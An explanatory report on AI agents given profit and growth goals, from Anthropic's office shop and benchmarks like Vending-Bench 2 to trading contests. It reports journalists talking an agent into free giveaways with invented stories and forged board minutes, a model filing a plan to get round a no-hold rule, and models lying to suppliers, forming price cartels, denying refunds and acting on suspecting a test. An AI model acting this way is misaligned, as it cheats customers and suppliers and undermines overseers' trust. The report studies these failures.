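Vending-Bench is better for comparing models, because Andon Labs gave them all the same simple set-up. By the summer of 2025 four newer models, including Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, had made money even in their worst runs, which none of the nine models in the original paper had managed. But Sonnet 4 averaged $968, less than half of what the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made, and its worst run ended below $500. It still avoided breakdowns like the one with the FBI. So newer models probably made the real shop more stable, but it's hard to tell how much they contributed to its profit.

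The supervisor, Cash, seems to have contributed little. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of an item. Some mornings, staff found that Cash and Claudius had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of Cash's work as chief executive, and notes that Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

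The shop also did better because Anthropic's employees were getting tired of asking for discounts. With fewer customers trying to take advantage of it, the shop would have improved even if the AI agent running it had learned nothing.

Claudius also remained naive about unfamiliar situations. An engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of a large quantity of onions for January, and both Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to employ people, and the pay was below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for that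 name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive, and the project's staff had to step in and give the job to Cash.

### The Wall Street Journal's machine

Anthropic and Andon Labs reported on their own work, and both had an interest in the result. Anthropic sells the model, and Andon Labs earns its money by working with AI companies. They reported failures frankly, but outsiders can't check their reports. Anthropic also lent a machine to a newspaper, which did its own reporting.

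The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by columnist Joanna Stern, covers three weeks in November and December. Claudius was again instructed to generate profits, this time starting with $1,000. The first version used Sonnet 3.7, and Stern had to approve every purchase. The second used Sonnet 4.5, with Cash in charge, and could place orders of up to $80 on its own. Stern received the goods, stocked the machine and logged its contents.

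At first Claudius refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then the newspaper let nearly 70 journalists into the Slack channel. One used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced two hours of free goods. A second journalist invented a company rule and told it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also bought the PlayStation, supposedly for marketing, as well as wine and a live fish, and gave them away. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red. The second version took over after a week, so if this machine had the same bankruptcy rule as the one at Anthropic, nobody enforced it.

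The new version stopped the giveaway and rejected requests for lower prices. The journalist behind the Soviet story then produced forged board minutes suspending Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash that this looked like fraud, and Cash demanded confirmation from a real board member. After the two agents discussed it further, Cash accepted the minutes anyway, and everything was free again.

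The second version did recognise the trick, which is some progress, but only for a while. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the growing pile of messages may have made the model lose track of its goals. The newspaper's trial is weak evidence of how Claudius would trade with ordinary customers, since the journalists were trying to break it. Still, Claudius had been told to make a profit and they persuaded it to give things away, which shows that someone who can talk to an agent for long enough may be able to replace its goal.

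By June 2026 Petersson was much more positive. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that after six months the office machine was doing so well it had become "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could now do much better. He offered no accounts to support this. By then Andon Labs had moved on to larger businesses, including a San Francisco shop called Andon Market.

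It had also given about 25 Fortune journalists a new agent, Vendo, to test before a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a request backed by a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But when dozens of orders came in at once, it lost track of several and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It ended up ordering everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. Vendo's goal was bounded, since it only had to get certain items to the conference by a certain day. It still made much the same bookkeeping mistakes as the agents that ran shops, so those mistakes can't all be due to open-ended goals.

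## Agents told to grow audiences, funds and trading accounts, 2024 to 2026

Some agents have been told to gain followers, raise donations or increase the balance of a trading account. They worked under looser limits than agents running shops, because a shop can only grow as fast as someone can buy and shelve its goods. Most of their deployers were putting on a show or running a test, so their choice of goal is weak evidence of what paying users want.

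### Truth Terminal

In 2024, Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher from New Zealand, created Truth Terminal, a bot that Walker (2025) profiled in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*. Ayrey trained an open model, Llama 70b, on conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus. He then gave it "limited autonomy" to post on X, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. It regularly wrote about "memetic fitness", or how well ideas spread. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) reports that Ayrey admitted the bot was only semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion, so it's unclear how many posts went out without his approval.

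On 9 July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the bot had posted. In October an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, inspired by the bot's posts, and sent some of it to the same wallet. Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in bitcoin* says the bot began promoting the coin after an X user encouraged it to. The price shot up, and at its peak all the GOAT in existence was worth almost $900 million, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Rise and Fall and Rise Again*.

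IQ.wiki puts the bot's own holding at 1.93 million tokens, worth about $1.6 million at the peak price of $0.85. That is 0.2% of the token's total value, which some people mistook for the bot's own wealth. Other people then sent the bot their own new coins, hoping it would promote those too. A later estimate put the whole wallet at about $40 million on paper.

The agent did little of this itself. It wrote most or all of the posts, and they attracted attention. Other people created the coin, pointed the bot to it and bid up the price, while Ayrey managed the wallet. Money doesn't seem to have been the goal. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* quotes Ayrey as saying he was "not a crypto person at all", and he seemed surprised when traders took up his experiment. The people who sent coins wanted publicity, which they could have got from any popular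 account.

### The AI Village

The AI Village is a public demonstration in which several agents, each with its own computer, work toward a shared goal while anyone can watch online. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested the format, originally with 100 agents each pursuing its own goal. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village* describes the organisers as a three-person team within Sage, a US charity. According to its page *Sage AI explainers*, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a $550,000 grant to Sage for public explainers and demonstrations, so the money was for showing people what agents can do, regardless of what the agents achieved.

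The first goal, in 2025, was to choose a charity and raise money for it. Four agents worked for about two hours a day over 30 days. They raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most effective. It set up the first donation page, sent a press release and was the only agent to keep a social media campaign going. OpenAI's o1 tried to build a reputation on Reddit, which suspended it for being a bot.

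The forum post *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities* gives an average of $8.27 raised per agent per hour, and a guess that the agents cost more than that to run.

Visitors could talk to the agents in a group chat, which both helped and distracted them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to thank donors at an email address it had made up, a person had to tell it that the address didn't exist. Other visitors asked for video games, a travel itinerary for Warsaw and Spanish maths lessons, and the agents often obliged. Even without distractions, the agents were poor at choosing subgoals. They spent so much time on progress trackers and reports that the organisers had to urge them to do something else.

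The organisers replaced GPT-4o on the twelfth day because it kept pausing itself for no reason they could find. The pauses were not a response to having raised enough money, so the organisers were not rejecting a satisficer, an agent that stops once its results are good enough. But a deployer who saw only that an agent had stopped could easily confuse an unexplained pause with satisficing.

After a holiday, the agents chose their own next goal: to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. They soon began looking for a venue. Unlike the fundraiser, this goal specified how much was enough. This is only one choice, but it suggests that agents free to set their own goals sometimes choose ones with an upper limit.

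In 2026 the organisers repeated the fundraiser with newer models, this time for Doctors Without Borders. *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, a progress report by the agent gemini-3-1-pro, gives the goal as raising "as much money as possible". The agents eventually raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total.

The newer agents were clearly more capable, and built several websites, a quiz and a promotional video. However, Tekofsky (2026) explains in *More capable AI, less money raised* that most of the 2025 donations had come from people watching the project. The second time, fewer people were interested and visitors could no longer join the chat. The first total therefore depended partly on the project's audience, much as HustleGPT's website got attention from its followers in 2023.

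The agents also aimed most of their publicity at other AI agents, which are unlikely to donate. Claude Opus joined a blogging site for agents and wrote 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025, but GPT-5.4 barely reached ten. Better models produced far more material but were still bad at judging what would bring in money.

### Alpha Arena

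Trading gives an agent a much clearer score. In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* states that each had "a single goal: maximize PnL", meaning profit and loss. Nobody could intervene in their trades. Every two or three minutes, the contest went through the same steps:

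1. A program sent the model recent prices, some standard market indicators and the state of its account.
2. The model chose to bet on a rise, bet on a fall, hold or close a position. For a new bet, it also set the size, the leverage, a confidence score and an exit plan.
3. The program carried out the order on an exchange called Hyperliquid.

Leverage lets traders bet more money than they put up. At 20 times leverage, the maximum in the contest, a trader loses the entire stake if the price moves 5% in the wrong direction.

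The goal had no upper limit, but the agents had few planning decisions to make. They couldn't read the news, trade anything except six cryptocurrencies or see a record of their earlier decisions. They had much less freedom to plan than Claudius had with its snack shop.

Each bet also had a stopping condition. On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000 on an account worth little more than $10,000. It planned to sell if the price rose to $111,000 or fell to $106,361. Over nearly 16 hours it reviewed the position 443 times and held it each time, until the price reached the higher figure and triggered a sale, for a profit of about $1,800 before fees. As with Claudius's sales targets, reaching the target didn't end the job, because the money could now go into another bet.

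The contest ended on 3 November after 17 days. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, shared. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场* (2026), an article in Chinese, gives percentage returns, which imply different balances for the four losers:

| Model | Balance in ForkLog | Balance implied by Sina |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
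| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,470 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,734 |

By either set of figures, the six models together lost between 28% and 30% of their money.

### Why one run says little about skill

Around 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had each more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) tested how impressive that was by simulating a trader who bet at random on the same cryptocurrencies, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. The random trader did as well as the best model in about 10% of runs. The contest had six models, and if six random traders' results were independent, the chance of at least one doing that well would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. This is only a rough guide, because real models trading the same coins would often win or lose together. The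 market turned soon after 27 October, and most of the gains disappeared.

Nof1 itself warns of the short run, the small sample and the influence of the prompt, and reports that rankings changed from one trial run to another. It is more confident that the models differ in trading style. Qwen consistently made the biggest bets, while Claude almost never bet on a fall in prices. Big bets make both large gains and large losses more likely, so the winner of a short contest may have won by betting big and getting lucky.

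In early trials, the models also traded so often that fees cancelled out their small gains, so Nof1 changed the prompt to encourage fewer, larger bets. In another trial version, Nof1 temporarily barred the models from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash's private reasoning included complaints about the rule. The model then filed a new trading plan to get round it and went back to holding.

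### Later trading contests

Nof1 ran a second round, called Season 1.5, for two weeks from 20 November 2025. Each of eight models traded tokens that tracked US technology shares under four sets of conditions, with $10,000 for each set. One set imposed strict limits on losses, one allowed extra leverage, and another showed the models how their rivals were doing. Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and together the accounts lost about a third of their value, according to a Bloomberg story in ThinkAdvisor (2026).

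Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.59% in the version that showed rivals' results and 12.11% across all four versions. It made 158 trades in its best version, where Qwen made 1,418. Qwen had won the first season, in a different market, with only 43 trades.

HKU Business School ran a similar test in 2026, described in *Testing AI in the Real World*. Ten models started in April with $100,000 each and traded on live currency, share-index and metals prices for six weeks. Their returns ranged from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek, which had come second in Alpha Arena's first season. GPT-5.4 made small bets and finished close to its starting balance. Qwen's good results in both tests are suggestive, but the tests used different model versions, markets and rules.

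Results across similar contests are also poor. The blog Flat Circle compared 11 of them, and the median model made money in only two. The contests are short and the agents lack the data and trading systems that hedge funds have, so better-equipped agents might do better. But even Azhang told Bloomberg that handing a language model money and "just having it go" is "not a thing yet".

Season 2 of Alpha Arena had not begun by late November 2026. Nof1 plans to enter its own models, with web search and more time to reason, and then to sell a system that lets ordinary investors build trading agents. In May it raised $15 million from investors including SUI Group, a listed company that holds cryptocurrency and hopes to use Nof1's models to earn returns on its reserves. There is clearly demand beyond this test for agents that can make money without a set limit, but so far none can do it reliably.

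### Always-on personal agents

In early 2026 many people began running their own agents. OpenClaw, a free, open-source program, connects a language model to its owner's messaging apps and accounts and keeps it available around the clock. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (2026) explains that the model starts each session by reading a set of files, including its instructions, a description of its owner, its long-term memory and a list of background tasks called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent can edit these files, so it could in principle change its own standing goals.

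A standing goal can still have an upper limit. An agent can't do better than keep the snack shop's shelves full or report every urgent email, but "Get me more followers every week" has no such limit. An owner could put either kind of goal in the same file.

Most of the uses that researchers describe resemble the first. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) lists as typical uses keeping track of messages, gathering information and helping with technical work, such as comparing image-recognition methods on the owner's data. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that acts for its user through email, the web and scheduled tasks. In its standard set-up, the assistant summarises new mail and never replies to it.

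*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examines what matters to OpenClaw's users, including cost, privacy and being able to review what the agent did. One user complained that it sent a Telegram message after every run, "even when the script finds nothing new", and another wanted their Mac back. These users wanted the agent to work without bothering them, which is different from wanting it to pursue more ambitious goals.

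Examples and complaints can't show how often owners set growth goals, and an owner whose agent is quietly trading or building an audience may have no reason to mention it. Still, the jobs that owners are known to give OpenClaw are mostly chores. These owners want the results for themselves, so their habits are better evidence of ordinary demand than a fundraiser staged for viewers.

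## Simulated companies scored on profit, November 2025 to October 2026

Since November 2025, researchers have built several simulated companies, put agents in charge of them for a simulated year or more, and ranked the agents by how much money they had at the end. AI companies compare their models on these jobs, which have little in common with the chores that owners give OpenClaw.

### Vending-Bench 2 and its Arena

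Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the basic job from the company's first simulation, running a vending machine, along with the $500 starting balance and the $2 daily fee for the machine's spot. A run now lasts one simulated year instead of 2,000 messages, unless the agent goes bankrupt first. The score is the final bank balance, so unsold stock no longer counts.

Andon Labs used lessons from its real machines to make the job harder. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try bait-and-switch tactics. Even trusted ones can deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The system prompt tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year, but there is no target balance.

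In a version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored on its own balance. The agents know that their rivals are AI systems, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, but they can't tell which models they are because each agent goes by a human name.

The best average score has almost tripled since the benchmark's early months:

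| Period | Leading model | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models to the ranking. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. The score excludes the cost of running the model, which was $810 a year for Astra and $104 for Sol. Subtracting those costs would cut Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

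Small gaps in the ranking mean little. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, but the leaderboard gives margins of error of $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7. Newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5, for example, earned less than Opus 5.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, quotes Andon Labs' explanation for the early gains. The best models no longer struggled to stay coherent for a whole year, so Opus 4.6 stood out for how well it negotiated, set prices and chose suppliers. It was also the first model Andon Labs saw going back to its own notes to check which suppliers had been good.

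Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Astra's average is about a quarter of that. The best score has risen by about $822 a month, and at that rate models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000. That target is only an estimate, though, and the rate of progress may change.

### What the agents did to raise their balances

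Claude Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers and fixed prices. In the Arena, it recruited all three rivals into a cartel, according to the website Claude World. Futurism reported that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the agent praised its own "pricing coordination". Claude also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later.

The business publication Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided against it. In its review of the year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved it hundreds of dollars. According to Claude World, it also got a 40% discount from one supplier by claiming to be a loyal, exclusive customer, when it had been ordering from that supplier's competitors.

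Anthropic's next models showed no steady trend in conduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in May, found none of the deception seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although Opus 4.8 still sometimes fixed prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in June, reported that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival offer and started every cartel in five Arena games. Fable 5 at one point ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

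In July, Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. TechFeed notes that Anthropic said on 25 July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be true, because a model may be honest in most situations and still lie when competing for money.

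An OpenAI model behaved similarly in a July game, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026). The agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

In the September runs, none of the three new models colluded, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but it lied to suppliers about what it paid elsewhere. On day 200 of one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were roughly what its last distributor had charged. In another run, it told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 per soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price.

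GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for and went on selling stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. Both Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 refused most refund requests. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

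In the published prompt, the agent is told only to make money, whereas poker players have all agreed to a game with bluffing. This difference weakens the comparison with bluffing games that leads some people to doubt that any of this is misconduct. Fable 5's own remarks also show that it could recognise price-fixing as wrong.

### Did the dishonest agents earn more?

Andon Labs' results allow a rough comparison between models. The column on lies covers only those involving suppliers, because the company's reports describe them in the most detail.

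| Model | Average balance | Lied to suppliers | Price-fixing in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | In all six games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | None found | Proposed it, then cheated |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | No |
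| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None found | None in five games in June |

Lying to suppliers had no obvious relationship to rank. The three models that didn't lie to them came first, sixth and last of the nine. Astra got the highest score without lying, but that doesn't show that lying is useless, because Astra may be better at the rest of the job.

Opus 4.8 deceived less than Opus 4.7 and earned much less, but Andon Labs found reasons other than honesty for the low score. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty. It also did much better when Andon Labs reduced how much it could reason, possibly because it then filled its memory less often.

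One of Opus 4.8's weaknesses might be related to honesty. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and inventing quotes may have helped it. But Fable 5 also lied in negotiations, and it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort.

Individual lies certainly paid off, as the 40% discount and the matched soda price show. To find out how much lying adds to a year's profit, Andon Labs would need to run the same model with and without a rule against lying, and report how often each model lies. Its posts mostly give examples, and a model that lied once in six runs would get the same "yes" in the table as one that lied to every supplier.

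Even that experiment would only measure how profitable lying is in this simulation. A language model plays the suppliers, and Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, warn that such a supplier can reward an agent's unrealistic promises. A real wholesaler might ask for proof of a rival's quote, or remember that a customer who promised loyalty never came back.

The results also can't show that the open-ended goal caused the dishonesty, because no agent had a capped goal for comparison. An agent that needed $5,000 and had only $3,000 might lie just as readily. But it would have no reason to keep lying once it reached $5,000, while an agent maximising its balance could gain from one more false quote on the last day of the year.

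### Four more simulated companies

Other researchers have built simulated companies in which persuasion is less effective. E-Commerce Bench, by Fan and colleagues, uses fixed rules to decide what price each supplier will accept, and a language model only puts the decision into sentences. CEO-Bench, by Chen and colleagues, also runs almost entirely on fixed rules, and it hides much of what a manager would like to know, such as how much each customer is willing to pay.

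*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents learn from experience. About a third of the clients offer good money and then secretly increase the workload, so that the agent misses its deadline and pays a penalty. The agent sees only its last 20 turns, so unless it writes down which clients to avoid, it can fall for the same trick again. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) adds legal requirements. An agent has to get approval before it sells in a new market, and faces large fines if it trades without it.

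| Test | Business | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| YC-Bench | A start-up with $200,000 and a fixed staff that takes on contracts for a year | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million; 7 of 12 models lost money on average |
| CEO-Bench | A software company with $1 million and no customers, over 500 days | Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above $1 million, in their best runs |
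| E-Commerce Bench | Up to four online shops with ¥100,000, over 365 days | GPT-5.6 Sol averaged ¥1,431,425 |
| Business Arena | A cross-border wholesale shop based on real Alibaba.com listings | 15 models averaged from $20,856 to $188,488; 51% of runs lost money |

No model in CEO-Bench did as well as a simple program that follows fixed rules. In Business Arena, the best strategy designed by experts earned more than twice as much as the best model. That strategy estimates demand, updates the estimate as sales come in, and uses it to set prices, advertising and orders. So in late 2026 the agents' results depended far more on their ability than on how strongly they pursued profit.

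Many agents also failed to notice when someone was cheating them. In YC-Bench, dishonest clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies, and half the models accepted these clients' contracts more often than random choice would have. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most in E-Commerce Bench but came 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud by others. That ranking doesn't measure whether the agent itself commits fraud, so it isn't further evidence that profitable agents are dishonest. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud by others but finished in the middle on profit.

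Most agents also did not get better at bargaining with practice. Fan and colleagues looked at 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, and 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting the price down over the year. The strongest improvement came from Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, a model made by the team that built the test.

All four tests are continuing tasks, meaning they don't end when the agent reaches a goal. Fan and colleagues argue that episodic tests, which do end at a goal, score only the final product, so they don't show whether an agent can recover from a failure or learn from events months earlier.

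That is a good reason to test agents on continuing tasks, but it isn't a reason to use a score with no maximum. These tests have no maximum score because their designers chose to score money. Keeping the snack shop's shelves full is also a continuing task. Researchers could run it for a simulated year, with late deliveries and dishonest suppliers, and score the share of days on which the shelves were full, which can't exceed 100%.

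### Scoring the steps as well as the result

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) is a different kind of business test, which gives the agent a definite job and checks the steps it takes. Its 50 tasks are based on the procedures of a large payments company. The agent has to find what it needs in 789 documents, some of them out of date, and ask a simulated customer for information and approval.

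Each run has to pass three sets of checks:

- **G (goal):** did the agent achieve what the customer asked for?
- **P (process):** did it have the right approvals, and did it follow the rules throughout?
- **F (protection):** did it leave alone everything it was supposed to leave alone?

Each is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so success is G × P × F. Suppose an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent that pays a $60 bill breaks the rule immediately, and a later refund doesn't change that. In four runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash met its goals and ended with enough in reserve, but failed because the balance had fallen too low earlier.

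Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 64.0% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all three attempts on only 40% of the tasks. The smaller model Qwen3.8-27B reached the goal in 42.0% of runs but also passed the other checks in only 32.7%, so almost a quarter of its apparent successes broke a rule.

Vending-Bench 2 has no equivalent of P or F. Andon Labs reads the agents' messages and writes about their lies, but the lies don't lower the score. Business Arena's fines do reduce an agent's profit, but an agent can still make money by breaking a rule. If it could earn $10,000 by trading without approval and the fine were $4,000, it would come out $6,000 ahead. In BizAgentBench, no amount of money makes up for a missing approval.

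### What a ranking without a ceiling rewards

An agent that treated $5,000 as enough in Vending-Bench 2 would stop looking for better deals once it reached that balance, and would then just keep the machine stocked so that sales covered the daily fee. Before February 2026, it would have been within $500 of the leading model. By September, the same balance would have left it outside the top ten, where the lowest score was $7,343. Such an agent's rank falls as other models improve, because the ranking gives no credit for stopping at a target.

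The leaderboard also doesn't show whether an agent earned less by choice or through incompetence. An agent that decided $5,000 was enough would rank next to one that ended with the same amount after losing half its earnings to fraudsters. In CEO-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and became more passive after building up cash. Its company dropped to zero customers halfway through the simulation, so the passivity probably wasn't a deliberate decision that it had made enough money.

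The test's prompt explicitly asks for the highest possible balance, so a modest agent that stops at a set balance only when its deployer specifies one would still compete normally. Limited-ambition agents, which keep their activities small whatever their instructions, would rank low, and for them a low score would be a sign that the design works.

How much this matters depends on whether developers care about the ranking. They publicise good results, as xAI did with the first Vending-Bench and Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. But Anthropic also released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, which both scored lower than earlier Opus models. This suggests that a bad result on a profit test is not enough to stop a developer from releasing a model that is better at other work. The evidence of pressure would be stronger if a developer had trained a model to earn more on such a test, or rejected one for stopping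 too early.

Andon Labs could remove the bias by scoring agents on the share of their runs that end above $5,000 without any lies or unpaid refunds. An agent that stopped trying to earn more once it passed $5,000 could then tie for first place, and one that earned $15,000 by cheating its suppliers would get no credit for that run. Developers who wanted to measure earning ability alone could still publish the average balance beside this score.

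### What the simulations leave out

Pan and colleagues argue that a real business is a poor place to first test an agent, because its mistakes could waste money, mislead customers or break the law. Nobody can repeat a real year under the same conditions, either. These are good reasons, but a simulation is convenient because it leaves out much of what restrains a business.

No regulator investigates a cartel in the Arena, for example. Petersson told Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* that Claude models "love to do price cartels, which is illegal". A real company might avoid price-fixing because it fears prosecution. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it thought the simulation might punish collusion, so a believable threat of punishment could well change what agents do.

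The simulated customers are also much easier to deal with than the people in Anthropic's office or at The Wall Street Journal. They buy according to a formula and sometimes ask for refunds, but they don't try to mislead the agent. Real customers spent 140 messages persuading one agent that it was a Soviet vending machine. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can keep to its goal when customers try to change it.

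The agents also increasingly recognise that they are in a test, which is harder to correct. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway", so the test may understate how honest it would be with real people. An agent that suspects its honesty is being tested might instead behave unusually well.

By November 2026 this had begun to affect the scores as well. Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from the original benchmark's paper, including how the simulation models demand, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and took customers' complaints for test questions. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it finished 12th. Andon Labs has since begun a test with real customers, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents come up with their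 own businesses.

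## Agents given research problems and research agendas, 2024 to 2026

Profit is a convenient score for a simulated company because anyone can count it. Research has no equally obvious score, so people who hand it to an agent have to decide how much of the goal to fix in advance. They have mostly used three types of goal:

| Goal | Example | When it ends | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
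| Named problem | Prove or disprove this conjecture | When there is a proof or a counterexample | How to attack the problem |
| Measured quantity | Get this model's error as low as possible | Never | Which changes to try |
| Research agenda | Discover something new about how language models learn | Never | The questions, the methods and what counts as a result |

A named problem is a bounded goal, however hard it is or long it takes. Improving a measured quantity has no end point, but someone has already chosen the quantity. Only a research agenda lets the agent decide what is worth improving, so it is the closest equivalent to telling an agent to run a business.

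### Named problems

In early November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computers that had been open since the late 2000s. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) credits a research system that the company built and ran on an unreleased Anthropic model.

The conjecture is about polynomials that take n bits and produce a number between 0 and 1. The degree d is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term. A bit's influence is how much the output tends to change when that bit flips. The conjecture, as stated in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), is that if the output has constant variance, at least one bit has an influence of at least 1/poly(d). This bound doesn't depend on n, so if the degree is low, at least one bit has a noticeable effect on the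 output even when there are a billion bits.

The chance that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, and its degree is at most twice the number of times the algorithm reads the input. An ordinary computer can therefore look for the influential bits and read those first. So a quantum computer can't usually answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. Swayne (2026) explains in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that savings that large require inputs with some hidden structure.

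People at the company chose the conjecture and designed the system. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), the system studied earlier results, proposed new approaches, tested its own reasoning and completed a proof on the third day. It then improved the proof twice, and every version passed a check in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. A complete proof was the problem's end point, but the work continued a little past it because a correct proof can often be made shorter or stronger.

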